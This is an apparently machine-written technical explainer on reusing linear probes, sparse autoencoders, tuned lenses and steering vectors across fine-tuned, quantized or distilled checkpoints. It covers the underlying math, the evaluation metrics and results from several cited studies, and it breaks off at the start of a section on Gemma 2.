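# Using probes, sparse autoencoders, lenses and steering vectors on a different model checkpoint

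## What a probe, dictionary, lens or steering vector is tied to

Researchers inspect and control language models partly through their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes when predicting the next word from its input text. They commonly use four tools for this. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. A tuned lens predicts the next word from activations partway through the model. A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the activations to change the model's behavior.

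Each tool is fitted to activations from one checkpoint, an exact set of model weights saved at one moment. The fitted tool, once saved, is called an artifact. Developers then fine-tune, compress or replace the model, and people often keep using the old artifact. The source model is the one the artifact was fitted on, the target model is the one it is now applied to, and frozen transfer means using the artifact on the target unchanged. Frozen transfer sometimes works very well and sometimes fails badly, usually without an error message. The failures matter most where a probe guards a deployed system. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes such probes as an increasingly common layer of safety systems, while the models under them keep changing.

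### Activations and hook points

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, or blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which works on each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream before block $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what the block computes, then

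$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last block, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that its linear structure doesn't single out any set of axes, so one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. But the numbers in a probe, dictionary, lens or steering vector are defined in one particular set of axes.

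A hook point is the exact place in the network where someone reads or changes activations. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, implements each one as a named component that normally passes its input through unchanged. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a user can attach a function there that copies the activation or returns a replacement for it. The hook point for the residual stream after block 5 is called "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" in the library's older interface and "blocks.5.hook_out" in the newer one.

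### The four artifacts as formulas

Let $x$ be the activation at one hook point and one token position. A linear probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b,$$

where the weight vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from training on labelled examples. With $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$ and $x = (1, 0.5)$, the score is 1. A logistic probe converts this to a probability, here 0.73, and a monitor raises a flag when the score passes a chosen threshold.

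A sparse autoencoder has two halves. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than dimensions in $x$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. A TopK dictionary keeps the $K$ largest entries. A JumpReLU dictionary, the kind in Gemma Scope, keeps every entry above a threshold learned separately for each feature. Suppose the encoder produces 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.3 before $\sigma$. TopK with $K=1$ keeps only 1.5, while JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every feature keeps both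 1.5 and 0.9.

The tuned lens, from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, is an affine map (a matrix and a shift) for each layer, followed by the model's own last steps:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U.$$

The documentation in FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* says the map is necessary because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. The lens reuses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, so anyone who moves it to another model has to choose which model's $W_U$ to use. Belrose and colleagues copy the affine maps and take $W_U$ from the target model.

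Steering replaces the activation at a hook point with

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is to average the activations on prompts that show a behaviour, do the same for prompts that lack it, and subtract. The strength has meaning only relative to the size of $x$. If the activations in the target model are twice as long, the same $\alpha v$ is a push of half the relative size.

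### What fitting costs

Of the four tools, dictionaries take the most computation to produce. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one on 800 million tokens for a single layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B. Each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The whole project, whose main release has more than 400 dictionaries, used over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give the amount of computation required as a reason to train dictionaries on a small model and transfer them to a larger one.

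Training a lens takes much less computation. The recipe of Belrose and colleagues runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, some 66 million in all, and needs no labels. Probes and steering vectors need very little computation, but a probe needs labelled examples. Duan used up to 1,000 for each monitored property. A team that retrains its tools after every update has to repeat this work each time and work out again what each feature in a new dictionary means.

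### What has to match

A fine-tuned model usually has the same width as its parent, so the parent's probe or dictionary will run on it without error even if the output is meaningless. Several other parts of the setup can also change the activations, even when the weights are identical.

These tools are tied to the tokenizer. If a different tokenizer splits a word differently, the activation at the word's last token comes from a different fragment. They are also tied to the chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that a program wraps around a user's message before the model receives it. Duan's probes read the final non-padding token of the formatted prompt, which in most templates is part of the wrapping rather than the user's words, so editing the template can change which token the probes read. The training data for the Gemma Scope dictionaries left out the tokens that mark the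 beginning and end of a sequence. Kissane and colleagues found that the beginning-of-sequence token has activation vectors of abnormal length in all the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models they examined, and a dictionary trained without such vectors can't be expected to reconstruct them well.

A dictionary is also tied to its hook point. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero and fitted dictionaries at three places in each layer, so "layer 12" alone does not identify one. The Mistral dictionary sits at "resid_pre" of layer 16, the stream as it enters that block, which is the same vector as the stream leaving block 15. Someone who reads the label as "after layer 16" gets a vector of the right width from one block too late. The software used to load the model can also change the activations. TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* documents an option that subtracts the mean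 from all weights that write to the residual stream, so one checkpoint can yield two sets of activations, depending on how a user loads it.

A sparse autoencoder also depends on how its training activations were scaled. Trainers often divide activations by a constant $C$, because their raw size can differ between layers by orders of magnitude. With $C = 50$ and a feature threshold of 0.5, a scaled activation for which the encoder gives 0.02 leaves the feature off, but the raw activation would give 1.0, ignoring biases, and switch it on. The choice of scale varies. Kissane and colleagues scaled activations to an average length equal to the square root of the model's width, which is 64 for Mistral-7B. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues scaled them to a mean squared length of 1, then multiplied $C$ into the biases and thresholds after training so that the published dictionaries accept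 raw activations.

Numerical precision probably matters least. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Lieberum and colleagues trained their dictionaries in 32-bit arithmetic, then ran both the dictionaries and the model in bfloat16. The change had a negligible effect on how well the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions.

### How a model changes

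Continued pretraining extends the original next-token prediction training to more text, often from a new domain. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and answers, usually in a chat template that the base model was not trained on. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model's own outputs get a higher reward, for instance from a program that checks answers. All three can change every weight but keep the architecture the same. "Fine-tuning" refers to any such further training on a narrower goal.

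In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student is typically smaller, and if its residual stream has a different width, the teacher's artifacts do not fit it.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a correction of rank 16, the rank Duan used, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. A runtime adapter stays in a separate file, and the serving software computes the extra term as the model runs, whereas a merged adapter has already been added into $W$. Both give the same outputs up to rounding, but a runtime adapter leaves the base model's weight files unchanged, so a check on those files alone would miss the update.

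Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, by rounding them to a small set of values. Some methods round the activations too. QLoRA trains a LoRA adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Setting individual weights to zero keeps the model's shape, but removing whole layers renumbers every layer above them.

Most published models are the result of such steps. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) traced 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, to 299 base models. Fine-tuning and quantization were the most frequent modifications. An artifact fitted on one of these base models could be applied to about 175 models on average. Only 17% of the variants had names that identified the kind of modification.

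### Why a repository name is not a version

Finally, a model's files can change while its name stays the same. Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder that records every saved change as a commit, and its owner can replace the files at any time. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) counted over 680,000 commits in 100,000 model repositories, an average of about seven each. Many of these surely changed only the description page. But Ajibode and colleagues found changes to the weight files in about a third of the repositories they studied, with an average of 12 changes in each of those. Under 7% of the models had a version number in the name. Some of the new files may contain the same weights in another format, so a third is best read as an upper limit on the share of repositories whose weights changed.

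Two people who load the same model name a month apart can get different models. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the software fetches the latest version from a branch called "main" by default. A branch is a pointer to a commit, and in the example in Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, "main" first points to "aaaaaa" and, after an update, to "bbbbbb". An owner can also repoint tags such as "v1.0.0", so Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a tool that scans Python code for security flaws, flags downloads by branch or tag and accepts only those pinned to a commit.

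A revision is one committed state of a repository, identified by a 40-character hash. The hash fixes every file in the repository at that commit, including the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and, if the owner stores it there, the chat template. It does not record the hook point, the scaling constant, the precision at which someone ran the model or any changes the loading software made to the weights. The hash can also differ when nothing relevant has changed. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* shows two commits of one small model that share a 321-megabyte weight file and differ only in the README. Checking whether two revisions have the same weights requires comparing the hashes of their weight files.

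### How to measure whether an artifact still works

The usual measure for probes is AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update lowers every score by the same amount. However, a monitor with a fixed threshold then misses cases it used to catch.

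Recall at a fixed false-positive rate better reflects practical use, because a monitor that flags too many harmless prompts is useless. If the threshold is set so that 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts exceed it, the false-positive rate is 1%. If 150 of 200 harmful prompts also exceed it, recall at that rate is 75%. This figure is unstable on small test sets. The largest datasets in Duan's benchmark have 1,000 balanced examples, with 30% held out for testing. That leaves about 150 negatives in the test set, so the 1% threshold depends on the scores of one or two of them.

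Dictionaries need other measures, such as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If three one-dimensional activations are 2, 4 and 6, guessing the mean gives a squared error of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Reconstructions of 2, 4 and 5 give an error of 1 and an FVU of 0.125. The FVU can exceed 1 if the reconstructions are worse than guessing the mean. For example, reconstructions of 8, 4 and 6 give an error of 36 and an FVU of 4.5. Some authors report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU and is negative in such cases.

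L0 is the number of active features, averaged over tokens. A code of (0, 3.1, 0, 0, 0.7) has an L0 of 2. A threshold dictionary's L0 can jump on unfamiliar activations, which is a useful warning. A TopK dictionary gives no such warning because it never keeps more than $K$ features per input.

Loss recovered asks how much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With $L_{clean}$ for the untouched model, $L_{SAE}$ for the model with the reconstruction in place and $L_{zero}$ for the model with the activation set to zero,

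$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{SAE}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}.$$

For Mistral-7B's chat model, Kissane and colleagues measured a clean loss of 1.70 and a loss of 10.37 with the residual stream zeroed. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.57 would score 7.80 / 8.67, or 90%. But that increase of 0.87 means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, only 42% of the probability it gave before. The score is high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any dictionary scores well by comparison. Kissane and colleagues themselves call this baseline very unrealistic. Lieberum and colleagues use the increase in loss as their main measure, which is 0.87 in this example.

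## Why a fixed readout can survive a change of weights, or fail

Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the new model's residual stream keeps roughly the same axes and a frozen artifact may still work. Two models trained from separate random starts have no axes in common, and a probe moved between them unchanged would give meaningless scores. After fine-tuning, whether the artifact still works depends as much on the direction in which the activations move as on how far they move.

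### From AUC to class separation

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its scores for harmful prompts have the same standard deviation and a mean of $d'\sigma$, so $d'$ is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations.

The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt's score minus a random harmless one's is positive. This difference is also Gaussian, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, because the variances add. Therefore

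$$\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below $z$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses the inverse, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$, to convert measured AUCs into separations. An AUC of 0.93 gives a $d'$ of about 2.09. The conversion is useful because AUC hardly moves near its ceiling: doubling $d'$ from 2.09 to 4.17 only raises it from 0.93 to 0.998.

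### What a rotation costs

Now suppose the activations themselves form two equal round clouds, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and centers separated by a vector $\Delta$. A probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1 projects each activation onto $w$. The projected clouds still have spread $\sigma$, since they are equally wide in all directions. The gap between their centers becomes $w \cdot \Delta = \lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. The probe's separation is therefore

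$$d'(w) = \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\cos\theta.$$

The best possible probe points along $\Delta$ and gets the full $\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sigma$. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to it keeps a share $\cos\theta$.

If a probe has an AUC of 0.93 on its source model, and an update turns the line between the two class centers by 30° without changing the distance between them, the separation along the probe's direction falls from 2.09 to 2.09 × cos 30° = 1.81. The AUC falls to about 0.90. A 10° turn would reduce the separation by only 1.5%. A 60° turn would halve it and lower the AUC to 0.77, and a 90° turn would reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

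The share $\cos\theta$ is relative to what a new probe could achieve on the updated model, which may differ from what the old probe achieved before the update. Suppose the update keeps all of the old $\Delta$ and adds a new component perpendicular to $w$, again turning the line between the centers by 30°. Then $w \cdot \Delta$ hasn't changed, and the frozen probe still has an AUC of 0.93. A probe fitted to the new model would reach a $d'$ of 2.41 and an AUC of 0.96. The frozen probe again keeps 87% of the available separation, but here it performs as well as it did before the update, so we can't tell from the angle alone whether an update has made a probe worse.

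### Movement that does not affect the score

The second case works because a linear probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along $w$. In the earlier example, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the activation $(1, 0.5)$ scored 1. Moving it by $(3, 6)$, which is perpendicular to $w$, gives $(4, 6.5)$, and the score is still 8 − 6.5 − 0.5 = 1. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the "probe-invisible subspace" of a set of probes as the directions that change none of their scores. For one probe on a model with 4,096 dimensions, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions.

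Real activation clouds are not round, so the share kept can differ from $\cos\theta$ in either direction. If both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction, the share is

$$\frac{w \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}\,\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}}.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the probe lies along the first dimension, where each class's cloud has a spread of 1. An update adds a component along the second dimension, which turns $\Delta$ by 30°. If the clouds have a spread of 3 in the second dimension, even a new probe would gain little from the added component. The frozen probe then keeps 98% of the available separation, more than the 87% predicted for round clouds. If the spread is only 1/3, the added component separates the classes very well, and the frozen probe keeps just 50%. Tsatsos found that the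 share kept was above $\cos\theta$ for distilled models and fell on both sides of it for instruction-tuned ones.

### A shift that AUC does not register

An update can also shift the scores of both classes by the same amount, which leaves the AUC unchanged but changes the error rates at a fixed threshold.

Suppose harmless prompts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms. If every score rises by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and false alarms rise to about 3.4%. For a probe with a $d'$ of 2.09, shifts in the two directions have these effects:

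| Shift of all scores | AUC | False alarms | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.24% | 23% |
| none | 0.93 | 1.0% | 41% |
| +0.5 | 0.93 | 3.4% | 60% |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured a much larger change. They set a probe's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on the base version of Mistral-7B, then applied the same probe and threshold to the instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by 0.0058. If the scores were Gaussian and had only shifted, the shift would be about 1.3 standard deviations.

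Updates usually change the spread of the scores as well. A spread 20% wider, with no shift, would raise a 1% false-alarm rate to 2.6%. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in mean and spread are enough to explain how the false-alarm rate changes. They shifted and rescaled the harmless prompts' scores from before each update to match the mean and standard deviation of the scores after it. This reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of the 120 combinations of update and layer where the rate had clearly moved. Adjusting the mean alone did so in 27%. The method can't forecast a change, because it needs the mean and spread of the new scores.

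Even a shift almost perpendicular to the probe's direction can matter if it is long enough. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The average harmless activation moved by 51 units, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations. The shift had a cosine of only 0.04 with the probe's direction, but that still amounts to about 2 units along the probe, and the share of harmful prompts above the frozen threshold rose by 27 percentage points. The same number of steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved the average by 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, and that share rose by only 4 points.

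Refitting the threshold corrects a shift in a probe's scores, but it can't restore separation that the probe has lost. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, showed this with artificial scores. A pure shift left the AUC unchanged, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when Varshney weakened the signal relative to the noise. Varshney recommends distinguishing the two problems by running the same prompts through both models and regressing the new scores on the old ones. A pure shift changes the intercept and leaves the slope at 1.

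### Dictionaries have thousands of thresholds

A sparse autoencoder's encoder is in effect a large set of linear probes, each with its own cutoff. A single probe is affected only by movement along its own direction. But a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its encoder directions normally span the whole space, and any movement changes the input to at least some features. If an update adds a constant vector $c$ to every activation, each feature's value before the cutoff shifts by its own entry of $W_{enc}\,c$. As in the threshold example, a feature that was active on 1% of tokens might then be active on 3% or on almost none.

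Many of these flips hardly affect the reconstruction, because the features near their thresholds are only weakly active. Suppose three features with perpendicular directions of length 1 have activations of 8, 5 and 0.52, and the threshold is 0.5. If an update lowers the last value to 0.48, that feature switches off. A third of the active features are gone, but the squared length of the reconstruction falls by only 0.3%, from 89.27 to 89. In a TopK dictionary, an update can replace an active feature with another whose value is nearly equal. If their directions are similar, this changes the list of active features but barely changes the reconstruction.

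Measures of overall model quality can also miss such changes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Duan ran a frozen dictionary on Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights to 7 bits. Perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction error, improved slightly, but 18.7% of the active features no longer followed their original activation patterns closely enough to meet Duan's standard for survival. Anyone who uses a dictionary to interpret individual features needs to test those features, since neither good reconstruction nor good perplexity guarantees that they still work.

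### A lens has two parts that must agree

The simplest lens, the logit lens, multiplies a middle layer's activation by the model's unembedding matrix, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) explains. The logit lens has no fitted parts that can go out of date. A tuned lens has an affine map for each layer, fitted to turn that layer's activations into the kind of final activations that one particular unembedding matrix takes as input.

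The final activations and the unembedding can change together without any effect on the model's output. Write the final activation as a row vector $h$ and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. If an otherwise identical model has the activation $hM$ and the unembedding $M^{-1}W_U$, the scores are the same:

$$(hM)(M^{-1}W_U) = hW_U.$$

Lee and Kondor proved the converse. If two models give identical scores on every input, their final activations and unembeddings must be related in this way, provided the activations span all dimensions and the unembeddings have full rank.

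A lens can fail if it combines parts from two models. Suppose the source model's unembedding reads the score for "cat" from the first coordinate and the score for "dog" from the second, and the target model's unembedding does the reverse. If the source's lens map outputs $(3, 1)$, the source's unembedding gives "cat" the higher score, but the target's gives it to "dog". Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap axes like this, but it can cause smaller mismatches of the same kind.

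A frozen lens can also fail when the axes haven't moved. Its map approximates what the remaining layers do to an activation. If fine-tuning changes those layers, the map still approximates the parent's versions of them, so its prediction may differ from the fine-tuned model's output.

### Reading a direction and writing one

A probe only has to track a property, but a steering vector has to change the model's behavior when added to its activations. The direction that tracks a property best is often not the one that steers best, even within a single model.

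Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is a signal, +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus random noise. The second coordinate contains only the same noise. A probe with weights $(1, -1)$ subtracts the noise and recovers the signal exactly. But the difference between the average true and average false activation is $(2, 0)$, so steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

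For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the best probe is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, while the usual steering vector is $\Delta$ itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They used three models from different developers and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on predictions for unrelated text.

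In all six combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, a direction with nearly the best probing AUC had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

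Probes and steering vectors also need different corrections when the model's coordinates change. If the target's activations are exactly twice as long as the source's, the steering vector has to double in length, but the probe's weights have to halve to give the same scores. More generally, if a matrix $M$ converts source activations into target activations, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Mv$. The probe should give each target activation the same score it gave the corresponding source activation, so if $N$ converts target activations back into source activations, the probe's weights $w$ become $N^\top w$. The two rules are the same when the change is a pure rotation.

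A probe's accuracy on the target doesn't show that a steering vector will work there. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the layers after the hook point. On the same text, the activations at the hook point are identical to the parent's, so a frozen probe has the same AUC. But the steering vector passes through different layers, which may amplify it, cancel it or turn it into some other behavior. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) found that probes could transfer well between unrelated models after a rotation, but they limited their study to reading activations because preliminary attempts at writing to them had failed their tests.

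### Why cosine similarity can mislead

People often check an update by computing the cosine between an old direction and a new one, or between old and new activations. In raw coordinates, a few very large values can determine the result. The vectors $(180, 3, 4)$ and $(180, -3, -4)$ have a cosine of 0.998, although their second and third coordinates have opposite signs.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports this in XLNet, an older language model, where one coordinate in the final layer averaged 180 and the others averaged about −0.08. In two of the model's layers, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. Subtracting one class average from another removes any constant part, but a coordinate that varies widely can still dominate the difference by chance. If its standard deviation is 100, the averages of two groups of 200 prompts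 will typically differ by about 10 even if the coordinate carries no information about the property.

Tsatsos found that raw cosines between one base model and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were held out. To fix this, Tsatsos divided each coordinate in both models by that coordinate's standard deviation in the base model. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the average cosines at the chosen layers by at most 0.013, so the exact choice of scaling seems to matter much less than scaling at all.

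A low cosine doesn't prove failure either. Two probes with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 1, their scores have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Alpman and Altun found that probes carried over from other models had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the target's own probes but kept about 95% of their above-chance AUC. The target's own probes had an AUC of about 0.79, so the round-cloud rule would have predicted about 0.54 for the carried-over probes. Directions with high variance also matched much better across models than directions with low variance, which probably explains part of the gap between the prediction and the result. Low-variance directions can greatly reduce the cosine between two weight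 vectors while contributing little to the scores. This uneven variance also helps explain why flexible maps between models can distort a probe's direction even when they fit ordinary text well.

Sampling noise sets a further limit on what a cosine can show. Two estimates of the same direction from different prompts will not agree perfectly. Varshney derived the expected cosine when a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and computes the difference in class averages on each:

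$$E[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts per class before the split, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread in a typical coordinate. With 256 prompts per class on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the expected cosine ranged from 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. A cosine of 0.98 between an old and a new direction could therefore reflect mostly noise at one layer and a real change at another.

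Varshney used this comparison to test the direction associated with refusing harmful requests in the same model, with 89 prompts per class. After simulated 8-bit quantization, the direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original, with no detectable movement. After 4-bit quantization, the cosine was 0.965. Split-half directions within the 4-bit model had a mean cosine of 0.980 with each other (standard deviation 0.005), so noise alone probably doesn't explain the lower figure. The direction had apparently rotated by about 15°. The cosine doesn't show whether steering along the old direction would still work.

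## Reconstruction tests of dictionaries and lenses on fine-tuned models

The belief that dictionaries and lenses usually survive fine-tuning comes mainly from a few studies in 2023 and 2024. Researchers applied a dictionary or lens from a base model, unchanged, to a fine-tuned version of that model. Most also trained a native one, fitted to the fine-tuned model's own activations, for comparison. This comparison is necessary because even a native dictionary has some reconstruction error, and only the error beyond that can come from the transfer.

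### A lens moved from LLaMA to Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues moved a tuned lens from LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They copied the lens's affine maps and used Vicuna's unembedding matrix. They also trained a native lens on Vicuna. They trained both lenses using a sample of RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data, and measured how far each lens's predictions were from Vicuna's final predictions.

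The copied lens and the native lens did not differ significantly on conversations from Anthropic's Helpful Harmless dataset. On RedPajama text, the copied lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, that is 1.2 bits per token, and the copied lens would give the tokens Vicuna favors only about 44% of the probability that the native lens gives them, on a geometric average. The native lens probably did better on RedPajama because it was trained on the same kind of text. The copied lens still did much better than the logit lens.

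Lenses generally seem to tolerate moderate changes. Within Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that the map for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small increase in loss. The increase was larger for layers whose activations had less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between similarity and loss increase was −0.78). If the same relation holds between models, comparing covariances would predict with little compute whether a lens will transfer.

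### Dictionaries for base and chat models

Kissane and colleagues ran the best-known test of dictionaries in 2024. They used the base and chat versions of three models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each pair they trained two dictionaries at the same middle layer, one on each model's activations, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then applied both dictionaries to both models on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile. They didn't use any chat formatting, and they excluded a small number of tokens with extremely long activation vectors. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

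| Dictionary | Applied to | L0 | Loss, clean → with dictionary | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% | 1,014 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 1.51 → 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% | 1,502 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% | 1,054 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% | 1,327 |

On the chat model, the base dictionary performed worse than the native one. Its squared error was about a quarter larger, it used 25 more features per token, and it raised the loss by 0.10 rather than 0.08. The percentage of loss recovered was still similar, at 98.85% for the base dictionary and 99.01% for the native one, because this metric uses a weak baseline in which the activations are set to zero.

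Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.28, more than twice as much as the base model's own dictionary did, and explained only 52.6% of the variance. It still recovered almost 97% of the loss.

Kissane and colleagues also tested the Mistral dictionaries on chat text. They had the chat model answer about 50 instructions, then reconstructed its activations on the answers. The native dictionary explained 54.4% of the variance and the base dictionary 49.7%. The native dictionary's score was 14.8 percentage points lower on the chat answers than on the Pile, while switching to the base dictionary on the Pile had lowered the score by only 8.3 points. So the kind of text mattered more here than which of the two models the dictionary came from, and a good score on web text doesn't show that a dictionary will work well on conversations.

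### Extreme tokens and the Gemma failure

Kissane and colleagues had excluded about 0.2% of the tokens for Mistral's chat model. About half of these were beginning-of-sequence tokens, and nearly all the rest were newlines. When they were included, the base dictionary's mean squared error on the chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, and its explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. The native dictionary still explained 69.4% of the variance. On Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary's explained variance fell to −160%, although the dictionary still recovered 93% of the loss. Briefly training the base dictionary further on the chat model's activations repaired most of this damage.

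Transferring dictionaries between the base and chat models of Gemma 2B failed even without the extreme tokens. The chat model's own dictionary raised its loss from 3.13 to 3.19 and used 60 features per token. The base dictionary raised the chat model's loss to 10.12, used 219 features per token and had an explained variance of −1,499%. On the base model, the chat dictionary activated an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 features per token and raised the loss to 98.30, compared with 12.45 when the activations are zeroed.

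Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. This is plausible, but they looked for the difference after they had seen the failure. Three model pairs, one that failed and two that worked, are too few to establish how much the weights can change before a dictionary stops working.

### Gemma 2

The failure did not recur in the next generation of Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues compared their base dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with native ones for the instruction-tuned version. They trained the native dictionaries on ordinary pretraining documents with the model's chat markers added, then tested both kinds on 1,024 answers written by the instruction-tuned model.

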